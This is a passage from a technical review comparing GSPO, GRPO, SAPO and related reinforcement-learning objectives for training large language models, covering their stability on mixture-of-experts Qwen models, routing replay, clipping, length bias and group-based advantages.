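Gao and colleagues also show that when the ratios within a response are close to 1 and to each other, SAPO acts like GSPO with a smooth limit. That limit is extremely loose. For a response at GSPO's upper cutoff, SAPO's gate would differ from 1 by about four parts in 100 million. SAPO therefore kept almost all the responses that GSPO would have discarded, yet it was more stable in these runs.

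They also compared the three methods on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles images as well as text, with two mini-batches per batch. SAPO again scored higher than both. But they acknowledge that all the methods may eventually become unstable, and claim only that SAPO stays stable for longer. In an outside test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Shen and colleagues found the reverse ranking. With eight mini-batches, SAPO averaged 51.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for GRPO and 59.1% for GSPO.

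### The December 2025 theory and experiments

In December, Zheng and colleagues returned to token-level ratios and explained when they are justified. What they want to maximize is the average reward, which for old responses means weighting each reward by the ratio for the whole response. If every token ratio is close to 1, it can be written as $1 + \delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, and the product of the ratios is approximately a sum:

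$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

The approximation leaves out products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$. The sum on the right differs from the sum of the token ratios only by a constant, so both have the same gradient. An objective that adds up token ratios therefore updates the weights in approximately the same direction as the true response-level objective.

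This requires the new policy to be close to the one that generated the text, so the training-inference discrepancy and policy staleness must both be small. In an MoE model, changes of expert increase both, and replay reduces them. The conditions are stricter for long responses because the sum of $\delta_t$ over all tokens must be small. If each of 10,000 tokens has a $\delta_t$ of 0.0004, the approximation gives 5, but the true ratio is about 55.

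The team tested the theory on another fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They used 8-bit numbers in the inference engine and 16-bit numbers in the training engine to make the discrepancy between them large. Their basic algorithm, MiniRL, used token ratios with clipping, corrected for the discrepancy and did not divide by response length.

With one update per batch, MiniRL was the most stable and scored highest. Adding length normalization lowered the scores, though training stayed stable. Removing the correction for the discrepancy made training collapse quickly, even with R3. R3 did not improve the full algorithm either.

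With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and replay, and runs with two and four mini-batches collapsed early if they lacked either one. R2 worked better than R3 with two mini-batches. With four and eight, R3 worked better, and R2 could not keep training stable. The team's explanation is that R2 leaves the first update unbiased, which matters most when there are few updates, while R3's closer match between the engines matters more when the data is staler.

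Zheng and colleagues did not run GSPO in these experiments. In a footnote, they mention clipping whole responses but leave it to future work because token clipping had "worked decently". So the results show that a token-level method needed replay under demanding conditions, but not that GSPO does.

The MiniRL results raise two other concerns about GSPO. First, GSPO divides by response length, which hurt MiniRL. Second, if the training engine recomputes the old probabilities, GSPO doesn't correct for the discrepancy between them and the inference engine's probabilities, and MiniRL collapsed without that correction. Both concerns also apply to GRPO in its usual form.

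### Tests by other groups

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test by training GSPO both with and without R3. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base fine-tuned on general instructions and made eight updates per batch. Without R3, GRPO collapsed at step 120, while GSPO with the July clipping limits remained stable for all 180 steps. GSPO's best average on four mathematics benchmarks was 66.8 without R3 and 69.0 with it. GRPO with R3 reached 68.1.

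When training started from a version of the model fine-tuned on long reasoning examples, GSPO without replay collapsed at step 90, while GRPO with R3 completed all 180 steps. This run made only four updates per batch, so a larger number of updates can't explain the collapse. However, the learning rate was twice as high, and GSPO was not tested with R3 in this setup, so it is unclear whether the starting model, the learning rate or the lack of replay was responsible.

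Ma and colleagues also trained with one update per batch. Plain GRPO collapsed at step 60 when training started from the instruction-tuned model and at step 105 when it started from the base model, and R3 prevented both collapses. Switching to GSPO would not have helped, because with one update per batch it makes the same updates as GRPO unless their ratios include the discrepancy between the training and inference engines. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from R3 with one update per batch. They attribute the disagreement to Ma and colleagues' shorter runs and smaller precision gap between the engines.

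Other groups' results differ as much. The table lists tests of GSPO on versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Test | Updates per batch | Replay with GSPO | Result for GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, July 2025 | 4 | None | Stable, and better than GRPO with R2 |
| Ma and colleagues, instruction-tuned start | 8 | None | Stable for 180 steps |
| Ma and colleagues, instruction-tuned start | 8 | R3 | Stable, with a higher score |
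| Ma and colleagues, reasoning-tuned start | 4 | None | Collapsed at step 90 |
| Gao and colleagues | 4 | None | Collapsed early, as did GRPO with R2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8, 16 and 32 | None | Close to GRPO at 8 and 16, three points lower at 32 |

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GRPO also had no replay, yet it completed 1,024 updates and averaged 49.2% on six benchmarks with 32 updates per batch. This is hard to reconcile with the July statement that GRPO needs Routing Replay to converge on MoE models. However, their responses were short, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and a penalty that began at 4,096, while Ma and colleagues allowed about 30,000 tokens. Adding R3 to Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, ReSPO, raised its late training score from 56.3% to 58.2%.

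*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on another MoE model, reports that GSPO "fails to maintain consistent convergence" in large-scale training. The version tested combined GSPO's ratio with a value model, so it was not the original algorithm.

Researchers at Alibaba have since used replay with GRPO to train much larger models. In *TRACE* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), they trained four Qwen MoE models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters, using GRPO, R3 and token-level ratios between the two engines. They were testing text generation with 4-bit numbers, which makes the discrepancy between the engines especially large.

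## Use in Qwen models and changes made by other researchers

Qwen's publications link GSPO to models from July to September 2025. By November the team had moved to SAPO, which it was still using in August 2026.

| Model | Date | Reinforcement learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | GRPO |
| Qwen3 updates (Instruct, Coder, Thinking) | July 2025 | GSPO |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | September 2025 | GSPO |
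| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | GSPO |
| Qwen3-VL | November 2025 | SAPO |
| Qwen-CUA | August 2026 | SAPO |

### From GRPO to GSPO

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) names GRPO as the algorithm for the reasoning stage, which used 3,995 problems with automatic verifiers. The team reports steady improvement over a single run, with no manual changes to the settings. Its example is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of which are active for each token.

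Two months later, Qwen wrote that GRPO becomes severely unstable in long training and can collapse irreversibly. This is compatible with the earlier successful run because that run lasted only 170 steps. During that run, the team also kept the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) from falling, which it considered crucial for stability.

In the same post, Qwen wrote that GSPO had contributed to the performance of the latest Instruct, Coder and Thinking models. It gave no figure for that contribution. The updated 235-billion-parameter models did score higher than the originals in Qwen's own tests:

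| Benchmark | Original, thinking mode | Thinking update | Original, non-thinking mode | Instruct update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 92.3 | 24.7 | 70.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 81.1 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.7 | 93.8 | 89.2 | 93.1 |
| BFCL-v3 (calling software tools) | 70.8 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 70.9 |

The scores for the originals come from the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), and those for the updates from the Qwen3-Next model cards. The score differences reflect every change between the versions. The original Qwen3 was one model with two modes, a thinking mode that reasons at length before answering and a non-thinking mode that answers directly. The team ran reinforcement learning on reasoning first, then merged in the non-thinking mode through supervised fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement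 learning on more than 20 general tasks. The updates split the two modes into separate models. The largest jump, from 24.7 to 70.3, is in the non-thinking mode, which the original reasoning stage did not train directly. This suggests that changes to the training program mattered as well as the new algorithm.

The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B would be an even worse basis for comparison. The original version was trained mainly to imitate larger Qwen models (distillation) and did not go through the full four-stage program.

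### Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-Omni

On the model card for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, Qwen credits GSPO with solving stability and efficiency problems that the model's architecture caused in reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the model's layers replace standard attention, which looks back at every earlier token, with a mechanism that compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The model also has 512 experts per layer, compared with 128 in Qwen3. The router picks ten of them for each token, and another expert is always active. Across 48 layers, the router makes 480 choices per token, up from 384.

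Stable training of such a model without Routing Replay would be good evidence for GSPO, but Qwen doesn't state on the card whether it used replay and gives no comparison with GRPO. The architecture also had its own stability measures. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement, the team normalized the router's parameters at the start of training so that every expert had an unbiased chance of selection. In the announcement, Alibaba Cloud claims faster reinforcement learning and better final performance, but gives no figures for either and doesn't mention GSPO. Qwen doesn't mention GSPO on the card for the Instruct version either.

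Qwen3-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video and answers in text or speech. Its text-writing component, the Thinker, is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The team trained it with supervised fine-tuning, then distillation from larger Qwen3 models, then GSPO.

This was a broader use of GSPO than the July experiments on mathematics and programming. Fixed rules supplied the rewards for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, one of two language models graded the responses, using a reference answer where one existed. The component that produces speech was trained differently, partly on pairs of better and worse speech samples. The report's text and audio evaluations compare only finished models, so they don't show how much the GSPO stage improved performance.

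### The move to SAPO

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team used SAPO, which applies a gradual cutoff to individual tokens, for the reasoning stage of Qwen3-VL, a family of models for text, images and video. The team trained on about 30,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and visual reasoning. In the published comparison with GSPO, by Gao and colleagues, SAPO performed better on a preliminary version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

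The Qwen team and XLang Lab used SAPO again in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) to train a model that operates a computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. The model has 397 billion parameters, with 17 billion active per token. Its score on a set of held-out tasks rose from 0.734 before reinforcement learning to 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 by the end of the run at 1,000 updates. The researchers found it important to reduce the weight of stale tokens faster when the advantage was negative. These results show that SAPO can train a much larger model than the 30-billion-parameter ones in Gao and colleagues' comparisons, but not how GSPO would have performed.

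It is less clear which algorithm Qwen used for its main models in 2026. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.5 in February. The model card lists "reinforcement learning scale" among the advances behind it, and The Decoder reported that the team attributed the improvement over Qwen3 to a much larger reinforcement learning phase, but neither identifies the algorithm.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from August, mainly covers the model's structure and pre-training, and its outline lists no section on reinforcement learning. *Alibaba details QwenGyre to accelerate extreme-horizon agent training* (Daws, 2026), from October, describes a framework for training agents on software engineering tasks that take several hours. A framework organizes sampling and updating, so its existence alone doesn't show which objective the team optimizes.

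### Use outside the Qwen team

GSPO is easy to adopt because it changes little of GRPO. In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, it is a setting in the GRPO trainer that computes importance ratios for whole responses instead of individual tokens. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also describes GSPO as GRPO with sequence-level importance ratios. Besides the Qwen team's argument that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, Lambert gives the practical reason that token ratios are often numerically unstable.

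Some researchers use GSPO as a standard tool while studying something else. *ACLArena* (2026) examines agents trained in several successive stages and uses GSPO as the only reinforcement learning algorithm at every stage. The paper justifies this choice with the Qwen team's argument about unstable token weights, so it is evidence of GSPO's influence more than of its performance.

Comparisons by outside researchers give less reason to expect a large gain. GSPO did slightly better than GRPO in Shen and colleagues' test, and about as well or worse in Chen and colleagues' runs. Both groups used GSPO as a baseline for their own algorithms, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

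### Equal weights for all tokens

Several proposed variants keep GSPO's averaging but use units smaller than a response. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that one ratio for a whole response obscures which tokens deserve credit, and proposes a hybrid of token-level and response-level optimization. *HISPO* (2026) similarly objects that GSPO treats an entire chain of reasoning as one unit. It divides the response into segments based on entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. *SSPO* (2025) uses parts of sentences as its units.

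The complaint about credit assignment rests on confusing the importance ratio with the advantage. A token with a ratio far from 1 can contribute nothing to the answer, while the decisive step can have a ratio of exactly 1. GRPO computes a separate ratio for every token but gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, so smaller units alone don't identify the useful steps.

The token weights within a response also usually differ only modestly. Gao and colleagues measured token ratios in more than 100,000 responses from a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one. The variance of the log-ratio within a response was typically below 0.02, a standard deviation of at most about 0.14. If each token kept its own ratio, most weights would therefore be within about 15% of the response's average.

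Using smaller units makes a bigger difference to clipping. In the earlier example, ten tokens in a good 1,000-token response became 1.5 times as probable and the rest did not change. GSPO drops the whole response because its ratio, 1.0041, is above the upper limit of 1.0004. An algorithm that divides the response into five 200-token segments and applies the same limit to each may keep most of it. If all ten changed tokens are in one segment, that segment has a ratio of 1.0205 and the others have a ratio of 1, so the algorithm drops 200 tokens and keeps 800. If each segment contains two of the changed tokens, every segment has a ratio of 1.0041 and the algorithm drops the whole response, as GSPO does.

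Splitting a response into segments saves data only when the changes are concentrated in part of the response. Because each segment averages over fewer tokens, its ratio is noisier and the clipping limits need new values.

### Response length

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) targets a length bias in GSPO, which divides a response's gradient by its length, as GRPO does. If two correct responses have the same advantage but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token in the shorter one gets four times the weight. This favors short responses among correct ones and weakens the per-token penalty for long wrong ones. The net effect on length depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

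A developer can simply remove that division from GRPO, but GSPO is harder to correct because the division comes from the root in the importance ratio, which clipping also relies on. The direct correction is to leave the ratio alone and multiply each response's contribution to the objective by its length:

$$J_i' = |y_i|\,\min\Big(s_i(\theta)\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}\big(s_i(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

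The factor $|y_i|$ cancels the $1/|y_i|$ in the gradient, so tokens in short and long responses count equally. Clipping stays the same. However, a 4,000-token response now has four times the total weight of a 1,000-token one with the same advantage, so a few very long responses can dominate an update.

The Qwen team's MiniRL results give some indirect support for removing the division, but they may not apply to GSPO because MiniRL doesn't use GSPO's ratio or clip whole responses.

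### Hard clipping

The third common objection is that GSPO's cutoff wastes data. With an upper limit of 1.0004, a good response with a ratio of 1.00039 counts in full, while one with a ratio of 1.00041 doesn't count at all, even though the two are almost equally stale. Gao and colleagues argue that no fixed range solves this, because a narrow one leaves too few responses to learn from and a wide one lets in noisy gradients from stale data. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* likewise argues that GSPO often needs conservative limits to stay stable, and that these can slow learning.

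The waste matters more when responses take more computation to produce. *Qwen-CUA* needed access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors to run its simulated desktops, where an agent may take dozens of actions before it receives a reward. Discarding such an attempt because its average ratio is slightly over the limit wastes far more computation than discarding a short mathematics solution.

Still, GSPO may work because it discards stale responses, as Yao and colleagues suspect from their test without importance weights. The evidence on softer limits is also mixed, because SAPO beat GSPO in the Qwen team's tests but lost to it in Shen and colleagues' test. Teams that propose an algorithm usually choose the settings for both algorithms being compared, so a variant's lead over GSPO in the paper that introduces it is weak evidence until another group reproduces it.

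### Long tasks and group comparison

None of these variants changes how GSPO computes advantages. Like GRPO and SAPO, GSPO scores each response against other attempts at the same task, which works less well as tasks get longer.

One problem is that a single reward covers the whole attempt. Suppose an agent completes 49 steps of an office task correctly and then saves the file in the wrong folder. If the evaluator gives no partial credit and other attempts succeeded, this attempt gets a negative advantage, and the update makes all 50 steps less probable. In *Qwen-CUA*, the team cuts long episodes into slices that fit in the model's context window and gives each slice the final reward. This lets the model learn from every part of the episode but doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The team's evaluators can award partial credit, which makes the final score more informative, but every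 step still gets the same advantage.

Hard tasks also often produce no signal. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and makes 16 independent attempts, all of them fail in about 44% of groups ($0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$). With success as the only reward, every advantage in such a group is zero, even though the group can take hours of interaction to produce. To avoid this problem, the Qwen3-VL team removed image-based problems on which a preliminary model failed all 16 attempts. This saves computation, but it also removes the problems from which the model might have learned the most.

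A value model, which PPO uses and GRPO dropped, addresses both problems in principle. It predicts the final reward from each point in an attempt, so a step that raises the predicted reward can get a positive advantage even if the attempt later fails. It can also provide a signal when every attempt in a group fails, because it compares each outcome with a prediction instead of with the other attempts. GSPO-token could use such step-level advantages but doesn't compute them itself.

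However, a value model still has the drawbacks that led DeepSeek to drop it, and *Step 3.5 Flash* found that combining one with GSPO's ratio doesn't guarantee stability.
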